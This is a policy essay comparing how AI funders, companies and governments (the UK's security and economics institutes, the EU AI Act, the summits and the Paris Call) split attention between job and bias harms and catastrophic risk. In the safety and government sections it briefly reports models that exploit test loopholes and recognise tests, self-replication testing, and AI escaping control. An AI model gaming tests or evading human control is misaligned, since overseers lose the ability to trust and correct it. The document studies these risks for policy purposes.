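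Current harms have more than twice as many indicators as existential safety, but they don't necessarily count for more, because the experts chose their own weights. Companies got low grades for existential safety, but a company could adopt every known method and still get a poor grade, because nobody knows how to control AI far more capable than people. Some reviewers have also long been concerned about extinction, including David Krueger, who initiated the 2023 statement. Another reviewer, Sneha Revanur, leads the youth group Encode, which also campaigns on algorithmic bias.

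The Index's reviewers emphasised one new present harm, military use of AI, after several companies dropped earlier bans on it. Employment isn't among the Index's key findings, but the institute's Pro-Human Declaration mentions broadly shared prosperity, so its campaign covers economic harm more clearly than the Index does.

### AlgorithmWatch and the case for specialising in present harms

AlgorithmWatch, a European non-profit, takes long-term risks seriously but works on problems that AI causes now or will cause soon. It develops ways to assess how an AI system affects people's rights, and investigates data centres, discrimination and the conditions of people who train AI. Before elections in Germany and Switzerland, it found that chatbots' safeguards against misinformation did not recognise and protect regional candidates.

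In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Müller and Spielkamp explain why their organisation doesn't try to divide its effort evenly between present accountability and long-term safety. They accept that work on each could inform the other. In their view, this stops being possible when someone multiplies a small chance of extinction by an almost infinite number of future people, because no present injustice can outweigh the result. They also object that rights aren't quantities to trade against a larger total.

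Their alternative includes a route from present harm to catastrophe. Violations of human rights could weaken democracy, weaker democracies could fail to cooperate, and governments that can't cooperate might fail to deal with an existential threat. This makes present injustice an existential risk factor and gives AlgorithmWatch a reason for its work even by its opponents' standards. Müller and Spielkamp say it would take empirical research to find out whether people systematically neglect such routes. The whole chain is also less likely than any one of its three uncertain steps. If each step had a 30% chance of following from the one before, the chance of all three would be 2.7%.

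The criticism of almost infinite numbers applies best to a funder who bases every decision on future generations. Grant figures give some idea of whether large funders do this.

### Grants from Coefficient Giving

Coefficient Giving is the largest of the funders here with a long record in AI safety. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports these commitments:

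| Area | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI safety, security and building the field | $168 million | $351 million | Over $1 billion expected |
| Biosecurity | $30 million | $65 million | Over $150 million so far |

In August 2026, it committed $352 million to the AI work, slightly more than in all of 2025. Its largest AI safety grant, $160 million, was for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. That grant is almost as large as the AI total for 2024.

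Coefficient Giving seems to divide its money among several moral priorities and then concentrate the AI share on catastrophic risk. It directed over $1 billion to all causes in 2025, according to *2025 Letter from the CEO* (Berger, 2026). If "directed" and "committed" mean roughly the same thing, AI safety received at most about 35% of that. The organisation is also giving much more to global health and farm animal welfare in 2026.

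Some of that share pays for economic research. Coefficient Giving approved $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI's progress and is adding work on the economics of AI. The total doesn't show how much will go to economics, but a grant listed under AI safety may also pay for research on jobs.

The organisation says it moves quickly mainly because powerful AI may arrive within a few years and because groups need time to hire before a possible wave of new donations. Its main constraint is staff time, so it has shortened investigations and lets a typical grant go ahead with one approval besides the investigator's. In one case, it approved $10 million 12 days after the first conversation, for an institute to bring mathematicians into AI safety. Specialists who already know the field can decide that quickly, but they would probably need longer to compare an alignment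 laboratory with a retraining scheme.

### Grants from the OpenAI Foundation and from funders of present-harm work

The OpenAI Foundation has far more wealth but a much shorter record. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), quoting the *New York Times*, reports that it gave about $41 million in 2025. That is 0.025% of its year-end assets, though it began the year with only $14 million on hand. By December 2026 it had approved $1 billion of commitments in eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026).

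Its main announcements in 2026 suggest different priorities from Coefficient Giving's:

| Area | Announced amount |
|---|---|
| Jobs and the economy | $250 million as an initial commitment |
| Life sciences | $100 million, mainly for Alzheimer's disease, and over $125 million for public health data |
| AI resilience | Over $130 million in its first grants |
| Communities and farmers | $50 million for local non-profits and $60 million for weather and crop-disease forecasts |

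The $250 million figure comes from Siddarth and Zaremba's *Economic Futures in the Age of AI*, and the health-data figure comes from Mahajan and Trefethen's *Public Data for Health* (2026). The OpenAI Foundation describes the grants to local groups in *Supporting Communities* (2026) and those for farmers in *AI forecasting for smallholder farmers* (2026).

Jobs and the economy therefore have almost twice as much announced money as AI resilience. Research on controlling AI gets only part of the resilience money, which also covers biosecurity, cybersecurity and young people. The amounts in the table add up to at least $715 million, so up to about $285 million of the approved $1 billion is missing from it. If the missing amount were close to $285 million and most of it went to resilience, resilience would have more than jobs and the economy. The foundation also plans to spend $25 billion on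 resilience and life sciences in the years ahead, but hasn't said how it will split the money.

Funders of work on present harms commit less money. In October 2025, ten US foundations, including MacArthur, Ford and Mozilla, launched Humanity AI, a plan to spend $500 million over five years on subjects such as democracy, education, work and security. That averages $100 million a year, about a tenth of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI safety in 2026. The foundations also fund AI work outside this plan, so their total is higher.

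The comparison supports Müller and Spielkamp's complaint that people worried about the distant future have outsized resources, at least within philanthropy, but it doesn't show that society as a whole neglects present harms, because governments pay for unemployment benefits, courts and equality regulators. It also weakens the older argument that hardly anyone pays for work on catastrophic AI risk. If returns are logarithmic, an increase in funding from $351 million to $1 billion would make the next dollar about a third as valuable, unless the danger has grown or better projects have appeared.

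### Why organisations combine or separate the work

The OpenAI Foundation has tried to treat economic harm both as part of safety and as a separate subject. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, Wojciech Zaremba, who co-founded OpenAI and leads the resilience programme, writes that the founders thought benefiting society depended mainly on solving alignment, and that he and his colleagues now see alignment as one part of the problem. He says that economic effects belong to the broader resilience agenda, but the foundation is developing a separate programme for them because the economic transition is so large.

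The boundary between the OpenAI Foundation's economic work and its resilience work is still unclear. Its job advertisement *Head of Econ Lab* lists the future of the economy among the resilience team's subjects, next to biosecurity and model safety. The Foundation's home page, as of autumn 2026, names three priority programmes, and the economy isn't one of them. The two kinds of work can apparently share an agenda while having separate budgets, though an applicant may not know which team to approach.

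The decisions an organisation faces seem to influence how it divides its effort. A company about to release a model needs test results within weeks, so it has staff who test for particular dangers. Its economists study changes that take months or years, and their results rarely affect whether it releases a particular model. This is a good reason for separate teams, but it also means there may be nobody responsible for considering the effects on workers when the company decides on a release.

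A single programme makes more sense when one remedy, such as independent audits, serves several purposes. Zaremba compares AI to electricity, which became safe through insulated wires, testing laboratories and national codes rather than any single fix. The easiest parts of a broad programme may grow fastest, and separate targets for model safety and jobs would show whether this was happening.

Specialising suits an organisation whose staff, donors and reputation are all in one field. AlgorithmWatch's knowledge of rights and local politics would be little help in reverse-engineering a language model, and Resolution would probably be just as poorly equipped to investigate biased welfare software. An organisation can specialise without thinking the other problem is unimportant, but it then depends on others to work on that problem and to notice questions that fall between the two.

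### Whether company research on jobs is public relations

Müller and Spielkamp argue that AI companies use safety research to look responsible while avoiding accountability for more immediate harm. People make a similar criticism of research on jobs, because a company can publish sympathetic reports on displaced workers while selling the product that displaces them. In December 2025 *Wired* reported that an economist had left OpenAI after complaining that its economic research was turning into advocacy. A senior executive replied that OpenAI had to build solutions as well as publish research on difficult subjects.

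The OpenAI Foundation has a financial incentive to avoid recommending policies that would reduce OpenAI's value, because nearly all its assets are its stake in the company. If its economists supported a tax that reduced OpenAI's value by 1%, the foundation could lose about $1.7 billion, nearly seven times its initial commitment to economic work. It might publish the recommendation anyway, but readers have good reason to check whether its research avoids such policies.

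Some company research is unflattering, which counts against the charge that it is self-serving. Anthropic has published a scenario in which nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed, as well as evidence that it is hiring for a smaller share of junior technical positions. Companies also have data on product use that outside economists can't collect. But unflattering findings aren't conclusive, because investors can also read a forecast of mass job loss as a sign that the product is powerful.

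Companies' concern for their reputation can also have useful results. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic. He says that once a few recruits have done this, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top". He is describing his own company's success, however, and the Index found leading companies weakening their pledges together in 2026, which suggests that competition can spread bad practices too.

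The better test is whether research leads the company to make sacrifices. Anthropic says its training delay is a substantial one because American companies in the race are rarely more than a few months apart. But its shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the delay. Other news may have caused the rise, but investors clearly didn't treat the delay as a disaster. For research on jobs, a comparable test would be whether the company redesigns a product to keep skilled people involved even though customers would pay more for full automation.

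Outsiders could also check the research itself. Anthropic has begun working with evaluators who have access similar to an employee's and can independently judge its safety practices. It could give labour economists the same kind of access to its usage data and let them publish without its approval. The data would still cover only Anthropic's customers, but the economists could find out whether the company had left out unflattering results.

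## How governments and international reports divide their attention

Governments can pass laws, pay unemployment benefits and use secret intelligence, which AI companies and charities cannot. These powers belong to different departments, so how officials define "AI safety" affects which department, if any, handles a risk. The definition has changed several times since 2023, but it has mostly excluded job loss.

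### Three summit declarations

In November 2023, the UK hosted the first global summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries, including the US and China, and the European Union endorsed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023). They called fairness, privacy and bias "critically important", but limited their joint agenda to the most capable models, where they saw potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" through misuse or loss of control. The declaration mentions employment once, in a list of areas where people already use AI.

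The priorities were almost reversed at the Paris summit in February 2025. The final statement lists six main priorities, including AI that improves the future of work (Office of the Prime Minister of Canada, 2025). The signatories also backed a network of observatories to study AI's effects on jobs. One three-sentence paragraph covers safety. In it, the signatories praise the earlier summits and promise more work on transparency and reliable information, but they don't mention catastrophe or loss of control.

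The UK and the US refused to sign the Paris AI summit agreement, for different reasons. According to ITPro's *UK and US reject Paris AI summit agreement*, the UK thought the text lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and failed to address national security. US Vice President JD Vance warned against over-regulation. HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* reports that he also dismissed fears about jobs, saying that AI "will never replace human beings".

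Both countries endorsed the less demanding declaration from the New Delhi summit in February 2026. India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) lists 90 countries and two international organisations as supporters.

| | Bletchley, 2023 | Paris, 2025 | New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters, including international bodies | 29 | 60 | 92 |
| US and UK | Both | Neither | Both |
| Catastrophic harm | Central | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
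| Loss of control | Named as a frontier risk | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Work | Named only as an area where people use AI | A main priority, with a network of observatories | Voluntary principles for reskilling |

Present harms gained little room when catastrophe was dropped, which suggests that the two concerns do not simply compete for space. The Paris statement did add work as a topic, but *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes a meeting where speakers dismissed existential risk as science fiction and discussion of current harms was "also notably muted". President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of private investment in French AI. The New Delhi declaration mentions neither job loss nor catastrophe, and presents AI mainly as a source of growth. Enthusiasm for investment may have displaced attention to both kinds of risk.

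This is weak evidence about governments' real priorities, because a text that 90 countries can accept will usually be vague, and each host chooses the theme. Spending and staffing are a better guide, and the UK has reorganised both.

### From "Safety" to "Security" in the UK

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, set up the UK's AI Safety Institute in 2023. The Independent quotes his promise that it would explore everything from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to "the most extreme risks of all".

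In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that it would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Other programmes in his department, including one that funds technical and social remedies for discrimination, would deal with bias.

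Loss of control stayed in the institute's remit. Kyle wrote that the government had to consider risks from the models themselves as well as from people who misuse them. Fraud and bias are both near-term harms, but the institute kept fraud, which fits a security agency, and dropped bias. The new boundary therefore didn't follow the usual split between near-term harms and existential risk.

The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* quoted critics including Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI's effects on society. Ian Hogarth, chair of the AI Security Institute, said its focus "from the start has been on security", according to Fortune (2025). That may describe the institute's work fairly, but it is hard to reconcile with what Sunak had promised.

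The institute still studies society. *Our Research Agenda* (AI Security Institute) lists six areas of risk: cyber misuse, dual-use science, criminal misuse, autonomous systems, societal resilience and human influence. For autonomous systems, researchers built 50 tasks to test the abilities a model would need to copy itself across the internet. The societal resilience team began with four priorities, which it describes in *Navigating the uncharted* (AI Security Institute):

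- Critical overreliance: operators of power grids or supply chains depend so heavily on AI that its errors cause widespread failures.
- Emotional dependence: people, especially young ones, become attached to AI companions that can manipulate them.
- Fraud and crime: criminals use AI for more convincing scams.
- Financial instability: AI agents trading with each other cause a crash.

The team lists the labour market only among the subjects it is also "interested in monitoring". It chose harms that it thought it could track and reduce, much as Amodei and colleagues in 2016 chose problems that were ready for experiments. By June 2026, the AI Security Institute's job advertisement *Research Engineer* described a Societal Impacts team working on crime, trust in information, psychological wellbeing and malicious social engineering. The institute's work on society mostly concerns people whom AI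 deceives, manipulates or harms directly, and seldom those whose work it takes over.

### A separate institute for the economy

For a few months the UK came close to combining the two subjects. In January 2026 the government published an *Assessment of AI capabilities and the impact on the UK labour market* (UK government, 2026), which found that many of the most important policy questions did not yet have clear answers. The government set up a Future of Work Unit to look for those answers, and the AI Security Institute provided a research arm.

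The first product was a randomised trial with 500 people, reported in *AI and the future of work* (AI Security Institute). Participants with access to a leading language model from early 2025 scored 25% higher on average than those without access, and earned 61% more points per minute. People who had to explain information to others finished 42% faster with AI, but those who had to plan and prioritise work showed no significant improvement. The sample was small for four separate tasks, and the institute calls the results preliminary. The trial also measured productivity, not employment.

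The institute next planned to test how well AI agents do the same tasks with minimal human input, a question more relevant to safety. Like METR's time horizons, the results could inform both employment policy and research on loss of control.

Some members of the House of Lords doubted that a security body could do this work. In a February debate recorded in Hansard's *AI* (2026), Lord Pitkeathley complained that the government did not appear to have tested a scenario in which AI destroys jobs much faster than it creates them. Lord Clement-Jones asked whether the institute had the expertise and dedicated staff for such risks. The minister, Lord Leong, replied that the institute was "well placed to work with" the new unit, but he did not answer the question about staff.

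In June the government created a second institute. *Introducing the AI Economics Institute* (UK government, 2026) explains that it belongs jointly to the Treasury and the technology department, is modelled on the AI Security Institute, and absorbs the Future of Work Unit. The new institute's chair is Simon Johnson, one of the three economists behind the proposals for pro-worker AI.

| | AI Security Institute | AI Economics Institute |
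|---|---|---|
| Subject | Severe risks from advanced AI | Productivity, jobs, growth and who shares the gains |
| Partners in government | Defence scientists, the cyber security centre, the Home Office | The Treasury, the tax authority, the statistics office |
| Information from companies | Access to several leading models before release | Workplace data from more than 20 employers, and skills data from LinkedIn |
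| Publication | Withholds some methods and aims because they are sensitive | Publishes selected analysis |

Economic harm now has its own institute, not just a unit with a research arm inside the security body. The institute provides evidence but doesn't set policy, and its mission doesn't mention loss of control.

### The International AI Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report*, in which scientists advise many governments, covers a broad range of AI risks. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the report, which began with the Bletchley summit. More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, published in February 2026. It sorts risks into three groups: malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malfunctions include loss of control along with ordinary unreliability. Systemic risks include effects on the labour market and risks to human autonomy, such as people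 losing the habit of thinking critically.

The first edition of the International AI Safety Report, published in January 2025, also had separate sections on bias, privacy, copyright and the environment. The second edition dropped those sections and concentrates on risks that emerge at the frontier of AI's capabilities. It still covers labour, so Bengio's team evidently regards job loss, unlike biased hiring software, as a consequence of advanced AI.

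The evidence for the two risks is of different kinds:

| | Effects on work | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| What researchers have observed | No clear effect on total employment, but weaker demand for young workers in some exposed jobs | Models that exploit loopholes in tests and can tell a test from real use |
| What remains a forecast | How many of the exposed jobs, about 60% in advanced economies, will change or disappear | Whether future AI could escape control and keep people from regaining it |
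| The main disagreement | Whether new jobs will make up for lost ones | Whether such an outcome is implausible, likely, or unlikely but serious enough to prepare for |

Bengio's team describes the range of expert opinion without averaging it into a single probability, and makes no policy recommendations. This lets economists who expect little change and researchers who fear extinction contribute to the same review. It also leaves the hardest decision to ministers, who are told that both risks are uncertain but not how to compare them. The judgement that current systems lacked the abilities needed for loss of control dates from early 2026, before the breaches at OpenAI and Christiano's warnings that autumn.

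### Europe's single law and America's narrower centre

The European Union's AI Act covers both concerns but sets separate rules for each. Software that ranks job applicants, decides on promotions or dismissals, or monitors workers counts as "high-risk". Its developers must manage risks such as discrimination and design it so that a person can oversee it. Employers must tell workers before using it on them. The Act also restricts emotion recognition at work, as HCAMag notes. The high-risk rules were due to apply in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them.

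Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have other duties, and a voluntary code of practice from July 2025 sets out how they can meet them. Companies that follow the code's safety chapter must always assess four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The Commission's AI Office supervises these models, while national authorities supervise most high-risk uses.

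Suppose a bank buys an AI agent, built on one of these models, to replace 500 clerks. The model's developer has to consider whether the agent could escape control. If the bank also uses AI to choose which clerks to dismiss, the AI Act's high-risk rules apply to that choice. The Act's employment rules cover AI used to manage workers or assess applicants, so replacing the clerks wouldn't in itself make the agent high-risk. Ordinary employment law would still require the bank to consult its staff.

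The US has a narrower approach. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It told the centre to arrange voluntary tests with AI companies and to concentrate on foreign AI systems and "demonstrable risks", giving cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons as examples but not loss of control. That July, the White House's AI plan assigned the study of AI's effects on jobs to the Department of Labor. The American and British institutes dropped "safety" from their names within four months of each other, but the British one kept an explicit programme on loss of control.

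### The Paris Call of November 2026

On 9 November 2026 Macron hosted another meeting, this time on the safety of advanced AI. The signatories of the resulting Paris Call made three main commitments, set out in the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026):

- Evaluation: a common framework for testing the most advanced models, with a focus on cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control.
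- Accountability: developers will disclose known risks, support independent testing "where appropriate", and be able to shut down models within their control.
- Warning: governments and companies will share information about serious incidents, and governments will offer confidential channels for whistleblowers.

The shutdown commitment covers training and internal use, which partly answers Leicht's worry about models that companies use only internally. But Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that the agreement sets no shared limits on risk and that CeSIA, a French safety group, thinks it lacks enforcement power. Google, Meta, China and the US did not sign, although the US treasury secretary took part in the discussions.

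The list of signatories was still changing. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names six governments and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The Dutch list, dated a day later, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the UK, but omits the company Sakana AI. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists verification as an urgent need, but the Canadian copy does not. Without verification, outsiders would have to trust the companies to keep their promises.

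The signatories promised nothing on jobs, wages or discrimination, and mentioned the economy mainly as something AI would improve. France had therefore hosted one meeting that prioritized work and hardly mentioned extreme risks, and another, 21 months later, that did the opposite. Public alarm had grown between the two meetings. In September, leaders from more than 20 countries had called for stronger human oversight of the most advanced AI, though France did not join them, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*.

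The omission doesn't show that the signatories consider jobs unimportant. Companies can promise to build a shutdown mechanism, but few would promise not to sell products that replace workers. Governments also discuss employment elsewhere. The French Ministry of Labour's *Pledge for a trustworthy AI* (2025), for example, refers to work by the OECD and the G7 and to a joint statement by labour and business groups.

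### Separate powers and risks without an owner

Governments have good practical reasons to keep these subjects apart. A team that tests whether a model can help build a weapon needs secret information, vetted staff and access to the model before its release. The AI Security Institute prefers recruits who are eligible for counter-terrorism clearance. Labour economists need tax records, surveys and the trust of unions, and their work is more useful if they can publish it. The remedies also differ. A labour ministry can pay for retraining without knowing how a model works, but it can't stop a cyberattack.

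Separation works less well when a risk depends on both subjects. Suppose an electricity company gives most of its control-room work to AI and lets experienced engineers retire without replacing them. An economist would see a few dozen lost jobs and higher productivity, and a security tester might find that the AI performs well and resists attack. Both might miss that nobody at the company could still run the grid by hand if the AI failed or stopped following instructions. The AI Security Institute's work on critical overreliance covers only the part of this danger that involves accidents and system failures. Neither British institute has the explicit task of studying gradual disempowerment.

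Even a purely economic risk may not be assessed by the department that would have to deal with it. According to PoliticsHome, the UK's employment minister said that the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays unemployment benefits, had made "no current assessment" of AI's potential effect on employment. She added that the government was planning for a range of outcomes. The technology department has done its own assessment, but the DWP is not one of the AI Economics Institute's two parent departments.

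Governments could cover more of these gaps without merging their agencies. At least one team, the AI Security Institute's Strategic Awareness team, may have people who understand both labour-market impacts and loss of control, since its job advertisement lists both as examples of the expertise it wants (reposted by IT Jobs Watch as *Research Scientist- Strategic Awareness*). The two institutes could also give a few staff a shared task, such as finding out which essential services still employ enough skilled people to operate without AI. The economists could use employers' data to find which services are losing those people, and the security researchers could test what happens to those services when the AI fails.
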